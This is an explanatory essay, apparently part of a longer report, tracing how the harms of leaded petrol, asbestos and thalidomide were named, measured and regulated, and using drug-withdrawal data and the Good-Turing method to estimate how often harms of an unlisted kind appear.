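Needleman and his colleagues compared 58 children whose teeth had high levels of lead with 100 whose teeth had low levels. The high-lead group scored about four and a half points lower on an IQ test, and did worse on tests of attention and of understanding speech. The team checked 39 other factors, such as the parents' education, and none explained the gap. Teachers also rated the classroom behaviour of 2,146 children without knowing their lead levels, and reported more problems in children with more lead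 in their teeth.

This was a modestly sized observational study. Children with more lead in their teeth often lived in poorer homes, and no list of 39 factors can include everything that differs between families. But problems rose steadily with the amount of lead, which is harder to explain away than a difference between two groups, and later research pointed the same way. According to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a review of studies from many countries, researchers now recognise no safe level of lead. Needleman overturned researchers' belief that lead poisoning was a short-term problem that doctors could easily treat, according to PBS's *The Man Who Warned the World About Lead*.

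The total damage from leaded petrol is hard to estimate because it consists of small losses to very many people. In 2022, McFarland, Hauer and Reuben combined national surveys of blood lead with records of leaded petrol use and estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points to lead, an average of 2.6 per person. The estimate is rough because it depends on how accurately they converted blood lead levels into IQ loss and includes lead from sources other than petrol.

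### How a small shift does large damage

A loss of two or three IQ points would make no noticeable difference to one person, but it matters across a population. IQ scores follow a bell curve, so a small shift in the whole curve changes the number of people with very low or very high scores by a large proportion.

IQ tests set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15. A score of 70, which doctors often use as a guide when diagnosing intellectual disability, is two standard deviations below the average, and about 2.3% of people score lower. If lead took three points from everyone, the average would fall to 97, a score of 70 would be only 1.8 standard deviations below it, and about 3.6% of people would score lower.

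| | Average 100 | Average 97 | Change per million children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | 2.28% | 3.59% | about 13,200 more |
| Above 130 | 2.28% | 1.39% | about 8,900 fewer |

The average has fallen by 3%, but the number of children below 70 has risen by more than half.

No doctor could identify the 13,200 children whom lead pushed below a score of 70. About 22,800 of the 35,900 children below 70 would have been there without lead, and nothing about a child who scores 68 shows whether she would otherwise have scored 71. One child's score can vary by three points between sittings. Each family would see a child who finds school difficult, as some children always have. Test makers also periodically reset the average to 100, which would remove a nationwide fall from the scores.

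The loss can be detected only by comparing large groups. If leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of each exposed driver by three points, the committee of 1926 could not have distinguished that loss from chance by giving its drivers IQ tests. It had 77 men in one group and 36 in the other, and with groups of that size, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about three points. To be likely to detect a three-point loss, the committee would have needed almost 400 men in each group.

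The committee did not give such tests, and nobody suggested that it should. Its members and the hospital director had imagined that lead could injure people who seemed well, but not that it could slightly lower the ability of millions of people without producing any cases to count. Henderson came close when he predicted a slow poisoning that doctors would miss, but he was still describing patients with an illness. Their concept of the hazard did not include harm to a population as a whole.

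US regulators acted before that idea was fully developed. In February 1972 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed the first health-based limits on lead in petrol, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*. The agency based its proposal on changes in the body's production of haem, the part of blood that carries oxygen, at blood lead levels above 40 micrograms per decilitre, about half of Kehoe's threshold. Few scientists would publicly support the proposal.

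The first large reduction in petrol lead came about because lead ruins catalytic converters, which clean other pollutants from the exhaust. New American cars needed these converters from 1975. A rapid cut on health grounds followed in January 1986. By then American drivers had burned more than six million tons of lead.

### Asbestos and the scarring of lungs

Large-scale asbestos mining began at Thetford in Canada in 1879. *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2001 study, traces the first warning to Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors. In 1898 she listed asbestos work among four dusty trades with an "easily demonstrated danger" to health. A government medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, jagged particles like glass. Deane wrote that where the dust hung in the air, the effects had proved injurious,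 as anyone might have expected.

A year later Dr Montague Murray of Charing Cross Hospital in London saw a man of 33 with damaged lungs who had worked with asbestos for fourteen years, ten of them in the carding room, where machines combed the fibres. The man told Murray that of the ten people working there when he started, he was the only one still alive. Murray described the case in 1906 to a government inquiry that was deciding which diseases should entitle workers to compensation. Asked about other cases, he said the disease was now less likely because factories took considerable trouble to keep people from inhaling the dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list. No one checked whether the nine colleagues had died, or examined the workers who remained.

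In the same year a French inspector, Denis Auribault, reported about 50 deaths among women at an asbestos textile factory and recommended machinery to capture the dust. Greenberg notes that the factory had switched from cotton to asbestos only five years before. Asbestos usually takes ten years or more to scar the lungs badly, so some of the women may have died of something else, such as tuberculosis. But the report was reason to investigate, and the French authorities largely ignored it.

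These warnings were correct about the harm and reached people who could act on them. Deane's words appeared in the annual report of the Chief Inspector of Factories, which politicians and officials read. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada had acted on similar information and were refusing to cover asbestos workers, long before lawsuits ruined asbestos companies. In Britain the factory department pressed for ventilation after experiments on rats in 1911, then twice decided that it lacked the evidence to do more.

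The first systematic measurement of the harm from asbestos came in 1930. E. R. A. Merewether, a medical inspector, and C. W. Price, a factory inspector, examined 363 asbestos workers. A quarter of them had asbestosis, scarring of the lungs caused by asbestos dust. Nobody with less than four years in the job had it, but 66% of those with 20 years or more did. These rates were probably too low, because the two men examined only people who were still at work and missed those who had left through illness.

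Deane had described this problem in 1898. Every unhealthy trade, she wrote, has some old workers who seem to thrive on it, but they are the ones who have outlived their workmates. She thought that only comparative statistics of deaths would convince people, and that inspectors lacked the time and opportunity to collect them. Merewether and Price came 32 years later and had a budget for their study, but they needed no instrument or theory that was unavailable to Deane's colleagues.

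In 1931 Britain became the first country to bring in rules on asbestos dust, along with medical checks and compensation. The rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and the authorities brought just two prosecutions under them before 1969.

### Two cancers that took longer

The reviewers of 1906 and 1930 were thinking about scarring. Lung cancer and mesothelioma have a different history.

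In 1932 an investigator told Britain's Trades Union Congress about three workers who had both asbestosis and cancer. Medical journals in America, Britain and Germany published reports of more cases during the 1930s and 1940s. In 1943 Germany began to compensate workers for lung cancer caused by asbestos. The reports described individual patients, so they did not establish whether asbestos workers got lung cancer more often than other people.

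The British manufacturer Turner Brothers had looked into the matter three times and found nothing, although its company doctor admitted that he knew no statistics. In 1953 it asked Richard Doll, an epidemiologist, to study deaths among workers at its Rochdale factory. Among 113 men who had worked there for at least 20 years, eleven had died of lung cancer, while Doll expected about one from national death rates. He put their risk at roughly ten times that of the general population. He published his results in 1955, after the company's directors had tried to stop him.

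Smoking made the pattern much harder to see. Later research found that asbestos alone raised the risk of lung cancer about fivefold, smoking alone about tenfold, and the two together more than fiftyfold. As more men took up cigarettes, lung cancer became common everywhere, and a worker's tumour could have come from either cause or both. Germany had accepted the link with asbestos while the disease was still fairly rare. Britain did not compensate asbestos workers for lung cancer until about 30 years after Doll's paper, and then only if they also had asbestosis.

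Mesothelioma is very rare in people who have not been near asbestos. In 1955 a doctor in South Africa, C. A. Sleggs, noticed several cases in the asbestos-mining region and sent some to J. C. Wagner, a pathologist. They toured the mining areas and asked families and colleagues where the patients had lived and worked. According to Gee and Greenberg, they traced earlier exposure in all but two of 47 cases. Many of the patients had never worked in the industry, and some had played on waste dumps as children. Wagner and his colleagues published their findings in 1960.

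Their findings changed people's idea of a dangerous exposure. Scarring and lung cancer generally required years in the dust, but a few months seemed enough to cause mesothelioma. In London, Muriel Newhouse used a hospital's records from 1917 to 1964 to study 76 more cases. Over half the patients had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, and a third of the rest had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory. The 1931 rules would have protected none of these neighbours, because the people who wrote them had no reason to think neighbours were in danger.

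### How a long delay hides a harm

Mesothelioma appears on average about 40 years after first exposure to asbestos, compared with 20 to 25 years for lung cancer. Such delays postpone discovery of the harm and also distort, in three ways, what people see in the meantime.

Growth in exposure is one reason people underestimate a delayed harm. Suppose a disease appears exactly 40 years after exposure and the number of people newly exposed doubles every ten years. This year's patients were exposed 40 years ago, when that number was one-sixteenth of today's, so doctors see one patient for every sixteen people exposed this year who will later fall ill. With a delay of 20 years, the ratio would be one to four. The same mistake is easy to make with any growing industry, and asbestos grew for most of a century. Gee and Greenberg put the peak of British mesothelioma deaths some 50 to 60 years after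 the peak of imports.

A second distortion comes from studies that are too short. If no tumour appears for 20 years, a study that follows workers for 15 will record none, however deadly the dust. Doll's result depended on including men who had worked in the factory for 20 years. The American doctor Irving Selikoff later found asbestosis in 339 of 392 insulation workers with at least 20 years of exposure, and lung cancer at seven times the normal rate. The excess cancer became statistically clear only after 25 years.

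Factories usually get cleaner over time, but illness reflects the dust of decades earlier, so managers can honestly say that conditions have changed. Nobody can tell whether the new conditions are safe for another 20 or 40 years, and by then they have changed again. Gee and Greenberg call this problem the "latency lacuna". Murray made the managers' argument to the 1906 inquiry. At a conference in 1964, researchers suggested that the dangers at Doll's factory might have been "completely eliminated". Five years later Britain set a new dust limit, and the epidemiologist Julian Peto later estimated that one worker in ten would get asbestosis at that level.

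A harm is harder to discover the longer it takes to appear and the more it looks like ordinary misfortune. Mesothelioma had the longest delay of the three diseases, yet by 1964, four years after Wagner's paper, most experts accepted that asbestos caused it. The disease is rare, so a few dozen cases in one mining district were enough to reveal the link. Lung cancer has another common cause, so Doll needed death rates to find the excess. The loss of IQ from lead shows up only as a lower average, with no individual cases to count.

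### When people named, measured and regulated each harm

The dates below show when someone first linked each product to a harm, when a study first measured that harm, and when a government first acted. Some of these dates could be revised to earlier ones if historians find older documents.

| Harm | Named | Measured | Regulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead: poisoning of workers who make the additive | 1922, Clark | 1924, Bayway | 1926, voluntary safety measures |
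| Lead: poisoning of the public by exhaust | 1922, Clark | 1926, study of 252 men, no clear poisoning | 1924, local bans, later lifted |
| Lead: injury without symptoms across a population | 1925–26 as a possibility, 1965 as a claim | 1979, Needleman | 1972, US proposal; 1986, rapid cut |
| Asbestos: scarring of the lungs | 1898, Deane | 1930, Merewether and Price | 1931, Britain |
| Asbestos: lung cancer | 1932, report to the Trades Union Congress | 1955, Doll | 1943, compensation in Germany; 1980s, tighter limits in Britain |
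| Asbestos: mesothelioma | 1940s–50s, scattered cases | 1960, Wagner | 1980s, tighter limits in Britain |

Four of the six rows don't support the claim that nobody could have known. Poisoning of workers, poisoning of the public and scarring of the lungs were familiar kinds of harm, and people named them before or soon after the products spread. Lung cancer from asbestos is a little different because nobody suspected it when mining began. But medical journals were describing it by the 1930s, and most of the world's asbestos was mined after that.

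Mesothelioma has the strongest claim to have been an unknown harm. No reviewer in 1898 or 1930 had any reason to check for it. The European Environment Agency dates the end of ignorance to 1959, which may be a few years late, because doctors had already seen some cases in people who had been exposed to asbestos. Even so, the link could not have been established from published work alone, and Sleggs and Wagner had to find it by going to the mines and asking questions.

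Silent injury from lead is the most debatable entry. The concept was arguably missing until 1965, because nobody before Patterson argued that typical lead levels were already harming a whole country, and nobody could measure lead well enough to support that claim. But the experts of 1926 arguably had the concept in outline, and they asked for research that might have filled it in. The evidence favours a verdict between the two. The experts knew there might be harm they could not see, but could not say what it would look like. They proposed a long follow-up at public expense, which could be done without that knowledge.

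For both products, acting on the known harm would also have prevented much of the unknown harm. As Gee and Greenberg point out, cutting asbestos dust in 1906 to protect lungs from scarring would have reduced the cancers that nobody yet knew it caused. Keeping lead out of petrol for fear of ordinary lead poisoning would have spared the children Needleman later studied. A reviewer in 1925 could therefore have made the right decision about leaded petrol without knowing all the harm it would do.

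Both products also went on causing harm long after people had the concepts needed to recognise it. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. Researchers there estimated that the country would have 52,600 asbestos victims between 1969 and 2030, and that a ban in 1965, when experts already accepted the evidence on mesothelioma, would have saved some 34,000 of them.

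## Could the tests of the 1950s have caught thalidomide?

Asbestos took decades to make people ill, and nobody could identify the individual children whom leaded petrol had injured. Thalidomide injured embryos within weeks of conception, and the damage was visible at birth. Even so, companies sold it for four years before withdrawing it.

### From launch to withdrawal

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal developed thalidomide as a sedative. In 1956 its researchers reported that mice survived doses of more than 5,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, while 300 milligrams per kilogram of phenobarbitone, a common sedative, killed half the animals given it. People could kill themselves with the sleeping pills of the day, so a pill with no apparent lethal dose was appealing.

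Grünenthal launched the drug as Contergan in late 1957 and advertised it as completely harmless. West Germany had no effective drug laws to stop it, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*. Contergan became the country's top sedative, and The Conversation's *Remind me again what is thalidomide* dates its spread as a remedy for morning sickness to the first half of 1959. Companies eventually sold it in 46 countries (Vargesson 2015, *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*).

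The first warnings about thalidomide concerned its effects on nerves. In October 1959 a neurologist named Voss told Grünenthal that three patients who had taken Contergan, its brand of thalidomide, for a year had nerve damage. The company replied that it had heard of no such side effects. According to *The History of Thalidomide* (Botting, 2002), pharmacists and doctors had been telling the company about cold hands and feet, tingling and giddiness since April. By the end of May 1961 there were at least 1,300 known cases, and Grünenthal took steps to make the drug prescription-only.

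Meanwhile babies were being born with phocomelia, a condition in which the long bones of the limbs are short or missing, so that a hand may grow almost directly from the shoulder. The Sydney obstetrician William McBride saw three babies with similar limb defects at his hospital between 4 May and 8 June 1961. He found from the mothers' notes that all three had taken thalidomide and no other drug. The hospital stopped using it on 13 June. McBride also told the Australian representatives of the Distillers Company, which sold the drug in Australia and Britain, but Botting writes that Distillers did not receive the representatives' report until 21 November.

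The Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz had been looking for a cause for months. When he asked one affected family about new drugs, they listed ten but not Contergan. According to the James Lind Library's *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect*, another mother led him to suspect the drug, because she had felt tingling and weakness in her hands and feet while taking it. On 16 November 1961 he sent Grünenthal a registered letter setting out his reasons. Grünenthal and Distillers withdrew thalidomide within weeks.

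By then thalidomide had injured about 5,000 children in West Germany and at least 10,000 worldwide. Vargesson estimates that as many as 40% of severely affected infants died, and nobody knows how many pregnancies ended in miscarriage.

Voss's letter warned of a different harm, and the warning was overruled. As with asbestos, acting on the known harm would have prevented much of the unknown one. If Grünenthal had withdrawn Contergan in April 1960, when Voss presented his cases to a congress, almost every child conceived afterwards would have been spared.

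### What scientists knew about harm to embryos

Thalidomide's suppliers later argued that companies at the time did not normally test drugs on pregnant animals. Whether that excuses them depends partly on whether anyone had reason to think a drug could deform an embryo.

In the early 1930s the American researcher Fred Hale fed sows a diet without vitamin A early in pregnancy. Their piglets had no eyeballs, and some had cleft palates, misplaced kidneys or defective hind legs. Hale concluded that a deficiency in the mother could disturb the control of her offspring's development. *From the Farm to the Lab* reports that the paediatrician Josef Warkany confirmed the finding in rats in 1946.

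In 1941 the Australian eye doctor Norman Gregg linked a set of birth defects to rubella in early pregnancy. Other doctors took some years to accept this because they thought only inherited factors could cause birth defects, according to *Better communication between experts is needed to solve the environmental origins*.

Researchers next found that chemicals could cause malformations. *Folate Deficiency and Folic Acid Supplementation* describes how drugs that block the vitamin folic acid caused multiple malformations in rats, and how doctors then saw the same effect in people with one of these drugs, aminopterin. They had used it in the 1950s to end pregnancies, and when it failed, some of the babies had malformations. In April 1957, months before Contergan went on sale, the journal *Pediatrics* published a comparison of "teratogenic chemicals" in rat and chick embryos, which Leck and Millar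 (1962) cite in *Incidence of Malformations Since the Introduction of Thalidomide*. A teratogen is anything that causes malformations before birth, so the hazard already had a name.

At least one company had also done the test. In 1954 the pharmacologist Frank Berger published his studies of meprobamate, another sedative. He mixed it into rats' food at three strengths, mated the rats in the twelfth week and found no defects in the newborns. Botting uses this study to show that the suppliers' defence was false.

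Berger's study alone does not show that testing drugs in pregnant animals was standard practice, and *Thalidomide and Congenital Abnormalities*, which reprints McBride's first published letter on the drug, says that it was not done at the time. But Berger had checked a drug for the same market for harm to the embryo two years before Grünenthal's first paper. People therefore knew of this kind of harm, and a maker of a similar product had checked for it, but Grünenthal had not.

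The case for Grünenthal is stronger on a narrower point, that a chemist in 1957 had no example of a drug that did severe harm to an embryo but little to the mother. Hale had starved his sows of a vitamin, and aminopterin is a poison that also harms adults. Thalidomide deformed children at doses that only made the mother drowsy, which even specialists in birth defects found hard to believe. But Berger had not needed such an example to mate rats and examine their young.

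### Would a test on pregnant animals have worked?

After the withdrawal, George Somers, chief pharmacologist at Distillers, gave thalidomide to pregnant rabbits. He reported in *The Lancet* on 28 April 1962 that their young had shortened front legs because the long bones had not formed properly, much like the defects in affected children. He had used 150 milligrams per kilogram, far more than people took, but blood levels of the drug in the rabbits peaked at only about three times those in patients. He later got the same effect with 30 milligrams per kilogram.

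Rodents are much less sensitive to thalidomide than humans. Mice given 4,000 milligrams per kilogram did not develop the typical defects, while 0.5 milligrams per kilogram is enough to cause them in humans, according to *Comparative Genomics Identifies Putative Interspecies Mechanisms Underlying Crbn-Sall4-Linked Thalidomide Embryopathy*. On that comparison, mice are at least 8,000 times less sensitive to these defects. Rat embryos more often die in the womb, and the mother's body then absorbs them.

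*Beyond Body Weight*, a 2026 review, attributes the disaster to the resistance of the rodents in the original safety tests. But according to Botting, nobody had given thalidomide to a pregnant animal of any species before doctors gave it to women, so the rodents' resistance matters only for judging what Grünenthal would have found if it had tested the drug on pregnant animals.

| Test a company could have run in 1957 | What later experiments suggest it would have found |
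|---|---|
| Dose pregnant mice and examine the young | Probably nothing |
| Dose pregnant rats and examine the young | Smaller litters, with few visible defects |
| Dose pregnant rats and open the womb before birth | Many dead and partly absorbed embryos |
| Dose pregnant rabbits and examine the young | Shortened front legs |

Other mistakes could have hidden the effect even in a sensitive species. Rodents usually give birth at night and often eat deformed young before anyone sees them. One group doubled the number of skeletal defects it found in rats by staining the bones with a red dye. The drug also breaks down quickly in water that is not acidic, so some later researchers were probably injecting solutions that contained no thalidomide.

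Scientists still disagree about how likely the tests of the 1950s were to catch thalidomide. Botting, who was defending animal experiments against antivivisection campaigners, has "no doubt" that the British testing rules of the early 1960s would have caught it. Those rules required tests on a rodent and the rabbit, at three doses, with a count of dead embryos. But the people who wrote them already knew about thalidomide, so the rules are weak evidence of what a company would have done in 1957.

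*Are animal models predictive for humans?* takes the other side and quotes the toxicologist James Schardein, who reported that tests in about 10 strains of rat, 15 of mouse and 11 breeds of rabbit, along with many other animals, had produced malformations "only occasionally". Botting also cites Schardein, for a list of 17 mammal species in which thalidomide causes malformations. Both statements can be true, because a species may react in some strains and at some doses but not others.

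A company that copied Berger would have used rats, and would most likely have seen smaller litters. A careful pharmacologist would have wanted to know why, but Grünenthal, which had told Voss it knew of no nerve damage, might have ignored the result. Tests on rabbits would have revealed more, and Grünenthal already had some. Its 1956 paper describes giving rabbits 100 to 500 milligrams per kilogram, a range that includes Somers's dose, for 30 days, which is about the length of a rabbit's pregnancy. The company could have mated the rabbits before giving them the drug.

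### Why Frances Kelsey held the drug back

American pharmacies did not sell thalidomide while it was on the market in Europe. The drug company Merrell applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval in September 1960. American law then required companies to show that a drug was safe, and approval was automatic if the agency raised no objection within 60 days. The file went to Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had joined the month before. In recollections published by the FDA, she says her supervisors gave it to her because they expected no trouble from a sleeping pill.

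Kelsey found about thirty doctors' reports in the application, most of which read like testimonials. The FDA's pharmacologist questioned whether animals had absorbed the drug at all. According to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, Kelsey's husband, also a pharmacologist, noticed the claim that thalidomide had no lethal dose and remarked that "no other substance can make that claim".

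They were right to be suspicious. Somers had also suggested in 1960 that the drug might seem harmless because so little of it dissolved in the body. When he gave mice a finely ground version in sugar solution, it was highly toxic. Grünenthal had taken the lack of deaths as proof of safety without measuring how much of the drug reached the blood.

Kelsey returned the application as incomplete, and Merrell resubmitted it several times. Early in 1961 she came across a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a Scottish doctor, Leslie Florence, about nerve damage in four patients who had taken thalidomide for 18 months or more. She thought this a strange effect for a simple sleeping pill. In May she wrote to Merrell that the company seemed to have known about the problem and not disclosed it.

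The nerve damage led Kelsey to ask about pregnancy. FDA staff had recently learned that newborns could not process the antibiotic chloramphenicol as adults do, and that hormones given to prevent miscarriage had masculinised some baby girls. Kelsey had also worked on quinine and embryos earlier in her career. She reasoned that a few months of thalidomide could injure an adult's nerves, and a fetus might be exposed to it for up to nine. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy, when, as doctors later found, it no longer deforms limbs.

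By her own account, Kelsey was not thinking of missing arms or legs. She objected "on theoretical grounds", because nobody had shown that the drug was safe. Her rule reversed the one Kehoe had offered for leaded petrol, under which sales would continue until someone proved an actual hazard. A reviewer following Kelsey's rule does not need to name the harm, only to notice that the evidence of safety is poor and have the power to wait.

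Timing also helped keep thalidomide off the American market. Merrell had agreed to warn on the label that the drug's safety in pregnancy was unknown, and it wanted to start selling before Christmas 1961, the best season for sedatives. KevinMD's *How one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster* (2019) quotes a 26 September memo in which Kelsey was still telling the company about her concern for the fetus. Two months later, news of Lenz's findings arrived from Germany. If Lenz had taken another year, thalidomide might well have reached American pharmacies with a warning that some women would have missed. The drawback of Kelsey's insistence on evidence is that it would also have delayed a harmless sedative with an equally poor application.

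The FDA never approved thalidomide, but this did not protect everyone in the United States. Merrell, the company seeking approval, had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors, who passed them on to an estimated 20,000 patients. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, recalled that about seventeen affected children were born in the country and that roughly half of their mothers had obtained the drug abroad.

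### Why doctors noticed missing limbs

Once a harmful drug is on sale, the chance of noticing depends heavily on how common the injury is without the drug. Suppose that 3% of babies have some serious malformation and that a new drug doubles this to 6%. To find out, researchers compare a group of women who took it with a group who did not. They usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of pregnancies they need in each group is approximately:

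n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ is 0.03, p₂ is 0.06, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection. The term in square brackets is 0.0855 and the denominator is 0.0009, so n is about 745 in each group. The study needs almost 1,500 pregnancies, all with good records of who took what and when. No single doctor would notice such a drug, because one who delivered 100 exposed babies would expect six malformed ones instead of three, and could easily see six by chance.

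Now suppose that the drug causes a defect that normally affects one baby in 100,000, and that three cases turn up among 10,000 births. The expected number is 0.1. The chance of three or more is:

1 − e^(−0.1) × (1 + 0.1 + 0.1²/2) ≈ 0.00015

The chance of a false alarm in a group of 10,000 births is about one in 6,500. A country with a million births a year has 100 such groups, so a false alarm would occur somewhere in the country in only about one year in 65. Three cases are therefore enough to show that something is wrong and to start an investigation, even without a comparison group.

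McBride's evidence was stronger. His hospital had 4,000 births a year, or roughly 400 in the five weeks that covered his three cases. At the same background rate, the probability of such a cluster occurring by chance would be about 1 in 100 million. The ward nurses grew suspicious after the second baby, according to EDSITEment. A gynaecologist in Munich who described a case in 1959 had searched the records of a Bavarian institution for disabled children back to 1913 and found no similar case.

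Thalidomide also damaged hearts, kidneys and ears. If it had caused only heart defects, which are much more common, doctors might have taken far longer to connect them with a sedative. The James Lind Library likewise credits the discovery to how striking and rare the limb defects were. Mesothelioma stood out for a similar reason, while detecting the loss of a few IQ points required comparing large groups of people.

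It was clear that something was wrong, but not what was causing it. Weicker, a German paediatrician, considered Contergan in August 1961, when it came up in five of his 20 cases. He dropped the idea because he had been led to believe that the drug was widely used in the United States, where there was no epidemic. Had he known that it was not, the same comparison would have pointed to the drug. East Germany, where it was not sold, also had no cases, according to Sydney University Press.

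Lenz found that 41 of 46 mothers of affected babies had taken thalidomide in early pregnancy. Unless about nine in ten pregnant women in West Germany were taking it, that was very hard to explain without a link to the drug. McBride reported severe malformations in almost 20% of babies exposed during pregnancy, compared with about 1.5% normally. For a difference that large, the formula above gives only about 40 women per group, though it is rough at such small numbers. A trial of that size in early pregnancy would probably have revealed the harm, but about eight children would have been malformed.

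### The mechanism came half a century later

Some experts remained unconvinced after the withdrawal. In April 1962 Warkany, whose experiments on rats had helped to found the study of birth defects, still doubted that thalidomide was responsible. Some women who took it had healthy babies, and some mothers of affected babies said they had never taken it.

Thalidomide causes damage only between about 20 and 36 days after fertilisation, so a woman who took it later could have a healthy child. Some women had taken it without knowing, in mixed remedies that did not name it. Warkany said the "real proof" came when the epidemic disappeared after the withdrawal, though nobody yet knew what the drug did inside an embryo.

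In 2010 Japanese researchers found that thalidomide binds to cereblon, part of the machinery cells use to mark other proteins for destruction. In 2018 two groups reported that the drug makes cells destroy SALL4 in this way. SALL4 is a protein that controls genes involved in building limbs, and people who inherit a faulty SALL4 gene can have defects similar to those thalidomide causes. *Beyond Body Weight* attributes much of the difference between species to variations in cereblon and in how it handles its targets. Nobody in 1957 could have used these variations to choose a test animal. Researchers still do not fully understand how the drug produces the whole range of malformations.

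Doctors now prescribe thalidomide for complications of leprosy and for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Because of what Lenz and McBride observed, the main safeguard is to make sure that patients are not pregnant. This safeguard can still fail. Vargesson reports that leprosy patients in Brazil have shared their tablets with people who did not know the danger, and that more children have been born with the same injuries.

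## How likely is a harm of a kind nobody has listed?

CFCs, leaded petrol, asbestos and thalidomide are famous because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often products go wrong. Estimating that rate requires counting everything that reviewers passed, including the products that never caused trouble. Drug regulators keep some of the best records for this.

### What turns up after a drug is approved

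Downing and colleagues studied all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. According to PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, they followed each medicine until February 2017 and counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American drug label) and safety communications from the agency. They found 123 such events, only three of which were withdrawals. According to Healio (2017), a medical news site, the events affected 32% of the medicines, and the first typically came about four years after approval.

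The Hospitalist reports the researchers' explanation for the harms found after approval, which is that most of the trials behind an approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If a drug destroys the liver in one patient in 5,000, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has an 82% chance of seeing no case, yet about 200 people will be injured once a million take it. Everyone involved knew that drugs can destroy livers, and the reviewers asked the right question but had too few patients to answer it. Because trials can miss familiar harms in this way, it would be a mistake to conclude that a third of new drugs harm people in ways nobody had imagined.

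The rate also depends on what researchers count. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that the agency approved early, on limited evidence, between 2011 and 2020. It reports safety actions for 69% of them, but most of those actions were additions to the "warnings and precautions" on the label, which Downing's team did not count. By Downing's definition, the figure would be at most 23%.

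Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) compiled the largest collection of drug withdrawals in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*. They searched World Health Organization lists, regulators' websites, reference books and medical journals for prescription medicines withdrawn anywhere between 1950 and 2014. They found 644 products and excluded 182, mostly herbal or over-the-counter products and those dropped for commercial reasons. Most of the harms behind the remaining 462 fell into seven categories.

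| Harm behind the withdrawal | Products | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Liver damage | 81 | 18% |
| Immune reactions | 79 | 17% |
| Nerve damage | 76 | 16% |
| Heart damage | 63 | 14% |
| Cancer | 61 | 13% |
| Blood disorders | 53 | 11% |
| Abuse and dependence | 52 | 11% |

Every heading names something doctors already knew drugs could do, so most of the 462 look like missed instances of known kinds of harm. Onakpoya and colleagues did not ask which harms were of a new kind, though, and a broad heading could still include one, such as an immune reaction that worked in a way nobody had described.

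Regulators based 71% of the withdrawals on case reports, in which a doctor describes one or a few patients and suggests that a drug was responsible. Case reports can reveal a harm only if someone can see it in a single patient and suspect the cause, which rules out harms like the IQ loss from leaded petrol. Counting every withdrawal as a new kind of harm would therefore give far too high a rate, but the list of withdrawals also omits any kind that nobody has yet recognised.

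Reviewers can also leave a known question unanswered for decades. *Evolving knowledge of the teratogenicity of medications in human pregnancy* (2011) examined how much doctors knew about the risk of birth defects from 172 drugs that the FDA approved between 2000 and 2010. The risk was "undetermined" for 168 of them, and 126 had no data on pregnancy. Drugs with an undetermined risk took an average of 27 years to get a more precise rating. These gaps remained even though the hazard had been well known since thalidomide, forty years earlier. A drug with an undetermined risk may well be harmless, so these figures do not measure harm of any kind.

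### Estimating the chance of a new type

Nobody seems to have counted how often a harm after approval was new in kind. There is, however, a statistical method for estimating how much is missing from a list. The British statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on wartime codes. If someone has sorted N observations into types, the chance that the next observation will be of a type not yet seen is approximately:

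P(new type) ≈ N₁ ÷ N

N₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once. If a regulator has 200 incident reports about a class of machine, and 12 types of failure appear only once among them, the estimated chance that the next report describes a new type of failure is 12 ÷ 200, or 6%.

This works because each report can be compared with the other 199. Most share a type with at least one other report, but the 12 one-offs do not, so each of those would have surprised someone who had read all the others. If 12 reports in 200 would have been surprises, 6% is a reasonable guess for the chance that the next report will be of a new type. The method does not require knowing how many types exist, though with only 12 one-offs the estimate could easily be several percentage points out. It also does not estimate how severe the new type would be.

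The calculation assumes that the next report comes from the same source as the earlier ones. That may be roughly true of lifts or passenger aircraft, but a new technology has few or no earlier reports. With none, the formula is zero divided by zero. With three reports of three different failures, it gives a 100% chance that the next report will be of a new kind. The use of a product can also change, as it did when CFCs moved from sealed refrigerators to spray cans, and then the old incidents come from a different source.

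Another weakness is that a list contains only recognised harms. Merewether and Price's 1930 study counted roughly 90 asbestos workers with scarred lungs. Those cases were all of one type, so N₁ is zero and so is the estimated chance of a new type, although the same dust causes lung cancer and mesothelioma. The two inspectors were looking for scarring, and a list made by looking for one thing will usually seem complete.

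The estimate also depends on how finely people divide the types. None of the seven headings for withdrawn medicines has exactly one entry, so the estimated chance that the next withdrawal will be of a new type is zero. Sorting the same 462 products by exact diagnosis would produce many headings with one entry, and so a much higher estimate.

### Why standard probability has no room for the unlisted

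Standard probability theory starts with a complete list of the ways the world could be, called states, whose probabilities must add up to one. If a reviewer gives 0.9 to "harmless" and 0.1 to "poisonous", she has nothing left for possibilities nobody has thought of, even if she would prefer to include them. An evaluator who scores an AI system's work against a fixed list of faults is in a similar position.

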